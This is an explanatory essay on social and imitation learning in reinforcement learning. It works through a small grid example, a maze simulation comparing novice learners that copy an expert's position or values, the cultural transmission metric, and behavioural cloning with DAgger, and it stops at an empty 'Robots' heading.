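# What a learner keeps from an expert after the expert is removed: policies, values, world models and goals

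## Training with an expert and testing without it

Many kinds of learners, from young animals to neural networks, train with an expert and later have to perform without it. The expert is an agent or a person that has already mastered the task. While the expert is present, the learner can watch it, follow it or train on its outputs. After the expert is removed, the learner keeps what it has learned but gets no more information from the expert.

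Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated a novice searching a maze that contains several rewards of different sizes. The novice first searches ten times alongside an expert that has already searched the maze many times and heads straight for the largest reward. The expert then leaves, and the novice searches ten more times alone.

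If the novice does well on its eleventh search, it may have memorised the expert's turns, or learned which squares are good to be in, where the walls are, or that the expert was after the large reward in the corner. Any of these could produce a good score in an unchanged maze. If someone moves a reward or a wall, the novice's score can depend on which of them it learned.

### The basic terms on a grid of six squares

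The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the terms in full generality, but six squares are enough to illustrate them:

| A | B | C (pays 10) |
|---|---|---|
| D (start) | E | F (pays 4) |

The learner starts at D and moves up, down, left or right to a neighbouring square. A wall separates B and E, and moving into it leaves the learner in place. Entering C gives a reward of 10, entering F gives a reward of 4, and either one ends the search. Every other move gives a reward of -1.

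A *state* is the situation the learner is in, here the square it stands on, and an *action* is one of the moves open to it there. A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *reward function* R(s, a) gives the immediate payoff: 10 for moving right from B, −1 for moving up from D. A *value function* gives the total reward the learner can expect from a state onwards:

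V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E is the expected value, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. In the grid, γ can be 1 because the penalty for each move already discourages detours.

Learners mostly work with a finer version, Q(s, a), which is the expected total from taking action a in state s and then carrying on. When every move has one definite result, the best achievable Q satisfies

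Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next square and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Working backwards from C fills in the grid. Q(B, right) is 10, Q(A, right) is −1 + 10 = 9, and Q(D, up) is 8. At E the small reward is next door and worth 4, but turning back to D is worth −1 + 8 = 7, so Q(D, right) comes to 6. These numbers contain a policy, because a learner that always takes the highest-valued action will go up, right, right. A policy does not contain the numbers: the instruction "up at D" gives no hint that going right would cost only 2.

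A *world model*, or transition model, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state. On the grid, it is a map showing that moving right from A leads to B and moving up from E leads nowhere. It contains no rewards. A *goal* is what an agent is trying to bring about, and the reward function represents it formally. This representation rests on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Murphy notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. This matters little on the grid, where the expert's goal is simply to reach C.

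*Model-free* learning gets values straight from experience, without a map. In Q-learning, the standard example, the learner corrects its estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the move turned out to be worth and what the learner had expected, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference to correct. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α = ½, and the learner repeatedly walks from D through A and B to C. After the first pass, Q(B, right) is 5, but Q(A, right) and Q(D, up) are both −½ because those moves brought only a negative reward. The second pass raises Q(A, right) to 1.75. Q(D, up) doesn't begin to rise until the third pass.

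*Model-based* learning adds a world model, which the learner can correct by a rule of the same shape:

P(s′ | s, a) ← P(s′ | s, a) + η [ δ − P(s′ | s, a) ]

Here δ is 1 for the square the move led to and 0 for every other square, and η is again a learning rate. Once the learner has the map and the rewards, it can work out the 10, the 9 and the 8 without walking the route again. Model-based methods usually need less experience than model-free ones but more computation at the moment of decision. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) illustrates this trade-off with learning curves for both.

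### What each kind of knowledge allows

A learner could keep the expert's policy, value function, world model or goal. This division follows *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (Wu, Vélez and Cushman, 2022), which describes people as copying a demonstrator's actions, inferring their values, or inferring their rewards and beliefs about the world. According to the paper, each strategy makes a trade-off between how much computation it takes and how flexible the result is. Changing one thing at a time on the grid after the expert is gone gives an idea of how much the results differ in flexibility.

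Suppose the learner starts at E instead of D. The expert always went D, A, B, C, so a learner that copied only the expert's actions has none for E. Copied values do better if they extend to E, where turning back has a higher value (7) than taking the small reward (4). Values that cover only the squares on the expert's route are no more useful than the copied actions. The difference is coverage, the share of relevant states and actions for which the learner has gathered data. A learner that has the world model and knows where the rewards are can plan from E as easily as from D. A learner that has only the goal knows it should reach C but doesn't know the layout, so it may well start by walking up into the wall.

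If we now put the start back and swap the rewards, C gives a reward of 4 and F gives 10. The copied policy still leads to C and earns 2, while the best route, going right twice, earns 9. Copied values also lead to C, and experience corrects them slowly. In the simulations of *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), model-free agents kept going to the old location for many episodes after the reward had moved, which made them much less likely to find the new location. The world model is as accurate as before, so the learner can replan as soon as it discovers the new rewards.

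A goal inferred from the expert may not remain useful after the swap, because the expert's earlier behaviour fits both "reach C", which is now bad advice, and "reach the largest reward", which is still good advice. *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms* (Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, 2023) includes a related weakness in an evolutionary model. Its goal-copying learners can cope with a change in which action produces which outcome, but if they copy someone who was already achieving the wrong outcome, they will achieve it too.

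The last change restores the rewards and moves the wall, so that it separates A from B and leaves a passage from E to B. The best route from D is now right, up, right, and it still earns 8. A learner with only the copied policy goes up to A and keeps walking into the wall until the search ends. A learner with copied values fails more gradually. With α = ½, each bump lowers Q(A, right) by ½, so four bumps lower it from 9 to 7, which equals the value of going back to D. At D, however, going up still has a value of 8, so the learner returns to A.

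The world model is now wrong in two places, but by following its plan the learner will discover only that A no longer leads to B. Its model then contains no route to C, so it will settle for F and a total of 3 unless it happens to try the new passage. The goal of reaching C is still correct, and although it doesn't specify a route, a learner with that goal has a reason to look for one.

The best thing to learn from an expert depends on what is likely to change, and people seem to pass on different things accordingly. In an experiment with 1,093 participants, Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman (2025) found that groups in a stable world mostly passed on procedures, while groups in a changing one more often passed on goals and causal facts (*Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*). It is less clear that individuals choose among social learning strategies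 by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman looked for this in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* and did not find it.

### Neighbouring fields

*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce an expert's actions, usually from recordings. *Distillation* trains a student model to match a teacher model's outputs, which can include the teacher's probabilities for options it did not choose. In both, the learner acquires the expert's behavior through training and stores it in its parameters. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) contrasts this with agents whose parameters stay fixed while they learn a demonstrated route and remember it within a single episode. "Keeping" something from an expert can therefore mean storing it in parameters or remembering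 it within an episode.

*Transfer learning* applies what an agent learned on one task to another. It needs no second agent, but it has the same difficulty with values. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives cases in which a learner can reuse an internal representation that predicts rewards even when both rewards and transitions change. In such cases, reusing a representation that predicts values can prevent the learner from ever finding the best policy.

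The corresponding subject in animals and people is *social learning*, which Gweon (2024) defines broadly in *Social Learning* as learning through social experiences such as observing or interacting with others. Psychologists distinguish imitation, in which the learner reproduces the action, from emulation, in which it adopts the goal. Children sometimes reproduce even steps that are plainly unnecessary. Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu write in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models* that chimpanzees tend to emulate and are poor at imitating new actions.

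### Measuring what survives

The simplest measure is the learner's score after the expert is removed, compared with the expert's score and the score of a learner that never had an expert. If the learner keeps learning alone, as the novices of Keßler and colleagues do, a late score mixes what it kept with what it has learned since, so the first few searches after removal are the most informative. A good score also does not show that the knowledge came from the expert. To test this, the Cultural General Intelligence Team borrowed a method from studies of animal imitation. Each task has two solutions, equally hard and equally rewarding, and the expert demonstrates one at random. An agent that keeps using the demonstrated solution in task after task must be using information from the expert.

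In a simulation, researchers can also compare the learner's internal estimates with the expert's. Keßler and colleagues correlate the two agents' Q-values and, separately, their transition probabilities. They use learners that trained alone as a baseline, because any two agents that learn the same maze will become somewhat similar. A learner can also resemble the expert and still be inaccurate. After the rewards change, the expert's old values are out of date, so the learner's values have to be compared with the optimal values for the new rewards.

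How well a learner adapts to a change gives indirect evidence about the same internal estimates, even in people, whose Q-values can't be read directly. Psychologists let participants learn a task, change either the rewards or the transitions, and record how well they adapt. A purely model-free learner should adapt slowly to both changes, and a model-based one quickly. In the human experiments that *Predictive representations* (2024) reviews, participants adapted to both but did significantly better after a change in rewards. This suggests that they partly used an intermediate form of knowledge called the successor representation, which stores how often each state tends to follow from the present one under the current policy. A learner that uses it can adapt easily to new rewards but has difficulty with new transitions. Those participants had no expert, but the same tests apply after an expert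 is removed. Keßler and colleagues swap rewards and shift starting squares but never move the walls.

For an expert that disappears partway through a task, the Cultural General Intelligence Team condensed the scores into a single number, the *cultural transmission metric*. They score the same agent with the expert present throughout (A_full), with the expert present for only the first half of the episode (A_half), and with no expert at all (A_solo). E is the expert's own total score in the episode. Then

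CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

Subtracting A_solo takes out whatever the agent could have done anyway, and dividing by E puts the remainder on the expert's scale. On the grid, let ten searches in a row count as one episode. The expert earns 8 on each, so E = 80, and some idealised agents would score as follows:

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
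| Follows, remembers nothing | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 80 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Does both imperfectly | 64 | 56 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fails throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The independent agent earns the same with or without the expert, so both differences are zero. The pure follower matches the expert while the expert is present and earns nothing afterwards, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that continues from memory earns just as much after the expert leaves halfway through, so the two terms add up to 1. Real agents score close to these values but seldom match them exactly.

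The team concede that CT does not distinguish well between perfect following and a mixture of imperfect following and imperfect recall, as the fourth row shows. A value of 0 is also ambiguous, because an agent can get it by either mastering the task or failing it. In one training run, CT rose to 0.75, approached 1 and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept climbing, because the agent had learned to solve the task without the expert. CT therefore needs to be read alongside the raw scores.

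To analyse more closely how well agents cope with new conditions, the team use a simpler ratio. The expert is present for the first 900 steps of an episode and absent for the next 900. The team divide the agent's score over all 1,800 steps by the expert's score over its 900. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but cannot remember gets 1, and one that follows and remembers perfectly gets 2.

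## A simulation that compares copied actions, values and world models

A novice can watch an expert's actions, but it cannot see the expert's values or its map of the maze. It could try to infer them, but many combinations of beliefs and goals would produce the same behaviour, and working through them takes a lot of computation. Uchiyama and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation, which they call *model-based assimilation*. The learner copies the expert's actions, which takes it to places it would not have reached alone, and its ordinary learning builds a map from what it finds there. Its world model comes to resemble the expert's without the learner ever considering what the expert believes.

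Keßler and colleagues tested this idea in their maze with six kinds of novice, none of which infers the expert's goals or beliefs. The simulation can therefore show whether simple copying is enough for a novice to do well alone, but not how much better a novice that inferred goals would have done.

### The maze

Each maze is a grid of 10 × 10 squares made from four blocks of 5 × 5. Each block has fixed walls and one square that can hold a reward. The program shuffles the blocks and rotates each one to one of four orientations, which gives 4! × 4⁴ = 6,144 possible layouts. It then assigns the values 0, 25, 50 and 75 at random to the four reward squares. Rewards are noisy, with a variance of 100, so a square with a value of 50 gives between 40 and 60 about two times in three.

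A search, or *episode*, starts on one of the four central squares, chosen at random. The agent loses 1 point for every move that brings no positive reward. The episode ends when the agent collects a positive reward or has made 40 moves. Ending at the first positive reward makes the largest one hard to find, because a novice that reaches the 25 first cannot keep searching. For an agent that knows the maze, the 75 is usually the best target even when it is farther away, since the difference between 75 and 50 offsets 25 extra moves.

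The expert is a model-based learner that has already searched the same maze alone for 120 episodes. It does not teach the novice or adapt to it. The novice learns from its own experience both in the ten episodes with the expert and in the ten without it. Keßler and colleagues ran three experiments of 1,000 simulations each.

### The six learners

Two of the novices are lone learners that ignore the expert and serve as a baseline. Both keep Q-values, correct them with the Q-learning rule, and turn them into choices with a *softmax* rule:

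π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The learner is more likely to choose actions with higher values, and β sets how much more likely. At the start square D of the six-square grid, Q is 8 for going up and 6 for going right. A learner with β = 1 goes up 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 goes up 55% of the time.

The first lone learner is model-free. The second is model-based, so it also keeps a map, which it corrects after every move. It uses the map through a method called Dyna-Q, in which it rehearses several past moves after each real one. For each rehearsal, it randomly picks a square it has visited and an action it has taken there, looks up the result in the map, and updates the Q-value as if it had just made the move again. The number of rehearsals varies randomly around an average, λ.

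Rehearsal speeds up learning considerably. In the earlier example with α = ½, one walk from D through A and B to C left the learner with a value of 5 for moving right from B and −½ for each of the two moves before it. If the learner now rehearses moving right from A and then moving up from D, those values rise to 1.75 and 0.125. Without rehearsal, it would have to walk the route four times before moving up from D had a positive value. Random rehearsals rarely come in this order, so in practice it takes more than two. The learner can also rehearse only moves it has actually made, so its map covers only the places it has been.

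The other four novices are also either model-free or model-based, but they use the expert. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) distinguishes four parts of a learner that advice can influence: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the decision itself. Keßler and colleagues had the expert influence the decision in two of these novices and the value function in the other two.

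In *decision biasing*, the learner mixes its own policy with a social one:

π_DB = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_social

The social policy always picks the move that brings the novice closest to the square where it last saw the expert, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets that policy's weight. A novice at D that would go up 88% of the time by itself goes up only 44% of the time if ω is ½ and the expert is on E. When the expert finishes first, its last position stays visible so that the novice can keep heading for it. The novice's Q-values change only through the moves it makes and the rewards it collects, so the expert affects them only indirectly.

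Keßler and colleagues adapted this rule from experiments in which people make one choice at a time. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) had groups of four people search grids of tiles for high payoffs. In their version of decision biasing, the social policy favours each tile in proportion to how many of the others have just chosen it. The maze has only one expert, so the adapted rule uses nearness to the expert instead of popularity. The learner therefore copies where the expert goes rather than which way it turns, and "follower" describes it better than "action-copier".

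In *value shaping*, the learner adds a fixed bonus κ to its own value for whatever it sees the expert do:

Q(s_expert, a_expert) ← Q(s_expert, a_expert) + κ

The learner does not have to be near the expert at the time. Once the expert finishes its search, the learner is on its own for the rest of the episode.

This rule goes back to Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, who found that value shaping explained people's choices better than decision biasing did. Their version has a ceiling:

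Q(d) ← Q(d) + α [1 − Q(d)]

where d is the choice the demonstrator made. With α = ½, three demonstrations take a value from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and no number of further demonstrations can take it past 1. The fixed bonus has no such limit. If κ is 5, three demonstrations add 15, and only the learner's own experience of the move, real or rehearsed, can bring the value down again.

The maze also allows a comparison that the original task did not. Najar and colleagues point out that in a one-step choice, raising an action's value has the same effect as adding to its reward or making the learner more likely to choose it. In a maze, the three changes can have different effects, because the Q-learning rule passes a bonus on one square back to the squares before it.

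### What happened when the expert left

| Learner | Expert present | Expert gone, nothing else changed | Expert gone, two rewards swapped | Expert gone, starts shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone, model-free | Well below the lone model-based learner | Above the model-free follower | No initial drop | Continues well |
| Lone, model-based | Best of the lone learners | Below the model-based follower and both value shapers | Drops, then recovers | Continues well |
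| Follower, model-free | Above both lone learners | Collapses to below the lone model-free learner | Largest drop | Collapses |
| Follower, model-based | Above both lone learners | Stays strong, level with the value shapers | Drops, then recovers | Improves slightly |
| Value shaper, model-free | Above the followers | Stays strong | Drops at first | Dips briefly, then recovers |
| Value shaper, model-based | Above the followers | Stays strong | Drops, then recovers to the best score | Dips briefly, then recovers |

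While the expert was present, having a map made no difference to how well a follower or a value shaper scored. The two followers scored equally well for ten episodes, and then one fell below a novice that had never used the expert. Nobody could have predicted this drop from the training scores alone.

Both followers collected large rewards during training because the expert led them there, but they learned different things from those walks. In a model-free learner, value spreads back from a reward by about one square per walk. Ten episodes from four different starting squares are often too few for that value to reach the beginning of the route, where the novice has to make its first choices alone.

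Meanwhile, the moves at the beginning have brought only penalties. On the six-square grid, after a learner has been led once from D to C, its value for going up from D, the correct move, is −½, and its value for going right, which it has never tried, is 0. After a second guided walk, the value of going up is −¾. If the guide now disappears, a learner that follows its own values will leave the route it has just walked twice. The same will happen in the larger maze wherever untried moves start with a value near zero.

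The lone model-free learner has had no expert to follow, but it has chosen its own actions from the first episode. It has probably found a reward close to the centre, and the value of a nearby reward spreads back to the start within a few episodes. It can therefore reach a modest reward, while the follower has learned only part of a better route.

Rehearsal solves this problem for the model-based follower. It takes the same guided walks, but between moves it carries the value of the large reward back along them, so its policy increasingly agrees with the expert's. It also ends up ahead of the lone model-based learner, which also rehearses but has fewer good walks to rehearse. Uchiyama and colleagues had proposed this process, in which the expert changes what the novice experiences and the novice learns from that experience on its own.

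Value shapers need less rehearsal because a single demonstration adds the bonus to every square of the expert's route. These bonuses are still there in episode 11, and from then on the learner keeps or corrects them based on the real rewards it receives. This is why the model-free value shaper, which has no map, did as well in the unchanged maze as the model-based follower.

Keßler and colleagues suggest this may explain why chimpanzees imitate less than people do. If copying actions helps only a learner that also plans with a world model, and chimpanzees plan this way less, copying would benefit them less. The team acknowledges that there is little research on model-based learning in other primates.

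### The effect of tuning

The collapse of the model-free follower may also be partly due to how Keßler and colleagues set up their learners. They used an algorithm to search for the settings that control each learner's behavior, such as β, ω, κ and λ, and that earned the most reward over 1,000 simulated mazes. The search counted reward from all 20 episodes for the lone learners, but only from the first ten, when the expert was present, for the social learners.

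Tuning of this kind favours reliance on the expert and ignores what happens after the expert is removed. When the algorithm tuned the social learners' learning rates, it repeatedly set them so low that the novices hardly learned for themselves and did badly in the test phase. Keßler and colleagues therefore gave the social learners the same learning rates as the lone learners.

That correction did not apply to β or ω. If ω is high, a follower's own values have little effect on its training score, so almost any β works while the expert is present. An unsuitable β could then lead to poor choices once the expert is gone. The model-based follower was tuned the same way and did not collapse, so the tuning doesn't make every follower fail, but we can't tell from the simulation how much it contributed to the model-free follower's failure. Tuning the followers on all 20 episodes would separate the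 two explanations.

The same asymmetry makes the success of some social learners more impressive, because they outperformed lone learners whose settings the algorithm had chosen partly for those test episodes. A small reservation is that Keßler and colleagues fixed the learning rates after seeing poor test performance, so the test phase somewhat influenced the design.

The simulation also removed the expert abruptly. The weight ω stayed constant for ten episodes, and the expert was gone in the eleventh. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a more gradual method. The learner keeps its own value function, learns a second one from the advice, and gives the second a weight in its choices that falls to zero before training ends. With good advice, such a learner improved faster than one without advice and still approached the optimal policy. If ω had faded gradually,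 a model-free follower would at least have had to act on its own values while the expert was still there to correct the results.

### How closely the learners came to resemble the expert

Keßler and colleagues define *value transfer* as the correlation between the novice's and the expert's Q-values, and *belief transfer* as the correlation between their maps. They use a rank correlation for the values, which depends only on their order. This matters for value shapers, whose bonuses can make their values much too high without changing which actions they rank first. They use the lone model-based learner as the zero point for the maps.

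Every social learner except the model-free follower had values closer to the expert's than either lone learner did. Both model-based social learners also had maps closer to the expert's than the lone model-based learner did, by about the same amount, although the follower had copied positions and the value shaper had adjusted its values.

Both kinds of resemblance were strongest near the rewards. Keßler and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer is greatest where it matters most for the task. The rules of the maze would produce this pattern without any special mechanism. Every successful search ends at a reward, whichever central square it starts from, so a novice led by an expert repeatedly passes through the last few squares. Those squares are also the first to gain value. However, the measure uses the distance to the nearest reward of any size, so it combines squares near the expert's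 target with squares near smaller rewards that the expert had no reason to visit.

Keßler and colleagues measured both correlations at the end of each simulation, so the correlations, like late scores, reflect both what the novice kept from the expert and what it learned in its ten episodes alone. A novice that had learned the way to the 75 would have kept walking roughly the expert's route, and each walk would have made its values and its map more like the expert's. Measuring the correlations at the end of episode 10 would show how similar the novice's values and map were to the expert's when the expert left.

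Part of the difference between social and lone learners could also come from tuning, because the algorithm chose λ, the average number of rehearsals, separately for each type of learner. A novice that rehearses more will learn better values from the same experience, with or without an expert. Giving all the model-based learners the same λ would rule this out.

Keßler and colleagues describe the social learners' beliefs as more accurate, but their measure compares one agent's map with another's, not with the actual walls. An expert that has gone straight to the same reward for most of 120 episodes should know that route extremely well, but it may know other parts of the maze less well, and a novice could come to share those gaps.

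### Swapped rewards and shifted starts

In the second experiment, the program swapped the values of two randomly chosen reward squares when the expert left. This change was fairly mild, because three of the six possible pairs do not include the square worth 75. In half of the simulations, then, the largest reward stayed where it was and the expert's route was as good as before. In the other half, the square that had been worth 75 became worth 50, 25 or nothing. Averaged over all six pairs, that square was still worth 50.

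The same arithmetic may explain why the lone model-free learner was the only one whose score did not drop at first. Learners that had done better before the swap had more to lose. A novice that has settled on the square worth 25 gains from an average swap, because that square is then worth about 33.

All the model-based learners recovered, and the model-based value shaper did best. Rehearsal helps because the learner can use a changed reward to update the values of other squares without revisiting them. It does not help the learner find the new location of the 75 reward, because the learner can rehearse only what it has experienced. A novice that goes to the old location and finds a reward of 50 has to end its search there, with a good payoff but no information about the rest of the maze.

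Keßler and colleagues then compared each learner's final values with the best possible values for the new rewards. Again, all the social learners except the model-free follower did better than both lone learners. The comparison included only squares that the learner had visited at least once, a reasonable way to avoid distortion. But this means a novice that knows one route well and nothing else can score as highly as one that knows the whole maze.

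The third experiment kept the rewards the same but moved each starting square one tile towards the corner of the maze. The lone learners' performance barely changed. Both value shapers briefly performed worse, perhaps because the expert's marked route began slightly to one side of their new starting squares. The model-based follower improved slightly, and the two model-based social learners stayed ahead of the lone model-based learner throughout the test phase.

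The model-free follower collapsed again, and Keßler and colleagues conclude that copying actions is fragile when the environment changes, unless the learner also has a world model. But this follower had already collapsed in the first experiment, when the only change was that the expert left. Its failures in the other two experiments are mostly the same failure, so they are not good evidence about how a follower that could manage without the expert would cope with a new start.

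The social learners' maps resembled the expert's about as closely after the shift as in the unchanged maze, and varied less between the two conditions than the lone learner's map did. However, a new starting square does not make any part of a map wrong, so there was little reason for the resemblance to disappear. Moving a wall would be a harder test, and Keßler and colleagues list the lack of such a test among their study's limitations.

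The scores give little support to the claim that copying passes on a world model in particular, because the walls are the same in all 20 episodes and good values are enough to find the way, as the model-free value shaper showed. The evidence for the world model is the correlation between the maps and the fact that a follower needed a world model to succeed. Moving a wall would show whether the novices had learned enough of the maze to find a new route or had mainly learned the expert's corridor.

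### What the novices could see

Value shapers generally did better than followers, and Keßler and colleagues link this to a general principle in reinforcement learning that values carry over to new situations better than actions do. But the two kinds of learner also receive different information. At every step of the expert's search, a value shaper sees the exact square the expert is on and the action it takes, while a follower sees only a position and has to find its own way towards it.

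Finding the way to the expert can itself require a map. The distance in the follower's rule is the number of moves to the expert's square, which a model-free learner can't count because it doesn't know where the walls are. The distance measure must either ignore the walls or come from outside the learner. If it ignores them, a novice can push against a wall that the expert has already walked around. Followers have the advantage that they can still see the expert's final position after its search is over, while value shapers get no more help at that point. A fair comparison between copying actions and copying values would give both learners the same observations.

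In a larger world, a novice may not see the expert for much of the time. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) measured performance by the number of achievements per episode. The expert averaged 15.84, agents that had it with them throughout averaged 14.44, and agents that lost it after 50 steps averaged 14.68. The cultural transmission metric was −0.056 ± 0.083, so the expert provided no measurable benefit. These figures imply that agents without an expert scored about 15.4, so they had little to gain from one. The paper also investigates whether the agents were within view of each other often enough to copy anything.

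Keßler and colleagues' novices also have the same rewards as their expert, so during training the expert's target is nearly always right for them too. In Witt and colleagues' task, the high payoffs were in roughly the same area for everyone, but each person's best tile was different, so copying someone else's best choice exactly did not earn the maximum. A model that treated what others found as a less reliable version of one's own experience predicted people's choices better than either decision biasing or value shaping. The novices in the maze cannot discount what they see in a comparable way, because their ω and κ stay the same however well the expert's choices suit them.

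## Copying the expert's actions

The followers in Keßler and colleagues' maze kept only what they had learned in the places the expert led them to, and stored none of its moves. The model-free follower had not learned enough this way to manage without the expert.

*Behavioural cloning* stores the moves themselves. Someone records the expert and cuts the recording into pairs, each made up of a state s and the action a that the expert took there. The learner then adjusts the parameters θ of its policy until the policy gives each recorded action a high probability in its recorded state, usually by minimising the log loss

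L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a | s)

over all the pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same method that trains a program to label photographs.

On the six-square grid, the expert's recording contains three pairs: up at D, right at A and right at B. None of them covers E. A neural network will still produce an action at E, but the training data doesn't favor a good one. The loss also contains no rewards, so a clone has no value estimate to correct when a move fails. A follower has values it can correct, but it learned them on the same three squares, so it is also poorly prepared for anything off the expert's path.

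Cloning also ignores what the actions are for. Suppose the expert habitually bumps once into the wall below B before going right. At B, the recording then contains "down" as often as "right". Because the clone's only input is its current square, it can't count bumps as the expert does, and it takes each action with probability ½. It bumps once on average, like the expert, but on one visit in eight it bumps three times or more. If the expert instead bumps twice, a clone that always takes the most frequent action never leaves B.

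### How small errors add up

A clone makes mistakes even on the expert's path, and each mistake can take it to a state that the recording does not cover. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the clone's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert's in the states that the expert visits. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost, then

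J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of a mistake, which is at most Tε over T steps. The other comes from the loss that follows, because a clone that has left the expert's path can lose up to 1 on every remaining step.

If a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step of a 100-step task and never recovers from its first mistake, the probability that it is still on the expert's path after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of steps it spends in failure is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 100, or about 37. A clone with the same error rate that recovers at once spends an average of 1 step in failure.

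| Steps in the task | In failure, never recovers | In failure, recovers at once | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

When a task grows from 10 steps to 100, a clone that never recovers from a mistake fails on about 70 times as many steps. Beyond 100 steps, this growth slows and the bound stops being informative, because the clone can't fail on more steps than the task has.

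The quadratic growth can actually occur, though, and is not just the result of a loose proof. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using its own previous output as input. With the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, the paper's formula for this example gives about 29 mistakes. This is the number expected if each error puts the program on the wrong track and only another error can put it back.

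### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the learner influence which states it trains on. The version that became standard is *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner clones the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and for every state it reaches, the expert gives the action that it would take there.
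3. The learner adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the learner keeps whichever of its policies does best on a validation test.

In step 2, the expert can also make each move with probability β, which falls towards zero over the rounds. This stops a poor early policy from filling the collection with states that a better policy would never reach.

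If a clone on the grid goes right at D by mistake, it ends up on E. The expert advises it to turn back there, which adds the pair (E, left) to the collection. From then on, a clone that makes this mistake loses two moves instead of the large reward.

Ross and colleagues call the greatest loss from a single mistake u, assuming that the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In terms of the Q-values from the grid, going right at D loses 8 − 6 = 2, and the worst mistake, taking the small reward at E, loses 7 − 4 = 3. A policy with error rate ε *in the states it visits itself* then satisfies

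J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

DAgger finds a policy with nearly this guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The guarantee is weaker if a single mistake ruins the rest of the task, because not even the expert could then recover, so u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. It can also be weaker because ε is now the error rate of the best available policy on all the collected states, which may be harder for a simple learner to fit than the states the expert visits.

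Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In one, a kart race on a track floating in space, a human showed the correct steering, and the learner computed its own steering as a linear function of a very small image of the screen. When the learner only copied the expert's driving, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no mistakes to recover from. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

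In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recording had no examples of what to do right in front of one. More expert data didn't help here either. DAgger's best version travelled 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where it raised the accuracy per letter from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, an error affects only one input to the next prediction, the previous letter.

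### Whether cloning needs the help

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap is much smaller than it seemed. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they show that a clone trained on n complete demonstrations falls short of the expert by at most about

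R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest total reward available in an episode and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If the total reward is fixed, as when the learner gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If every step pays a reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows linearly.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues study how ε depends on the data, and a longer demonstration contains more examples. Suppose a task grows from 100 steps to 200 while the number of demonstrations stays the same. With twice as many pairs to learn from, the clone's error rate might fall from 1% to 0.5%. Its chance of making any mistake during the task would then stay at 63%, and a clone that never recovers from a mistake would still spend 37%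 of its time in failure. If the error rate had stayed at 1%, that share would have risen to 57%.

The result requires that the expert's policy be among those the learner can represent. Training must use the log loss, which heavily penalizes giving a low probability to anything the expert did. The same parameters must also serve every step, because a learner with a separate policy for each step has more to learn as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in the worst case, though it may still help on particular problems.

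The kart learner probably failed the first condition, since a linear function of a few hundred pixels can hardly reproduce a person's steering. Such a learner will make errors however many laps it sees, so where it ends up after an error matters a great deal.

### Robots

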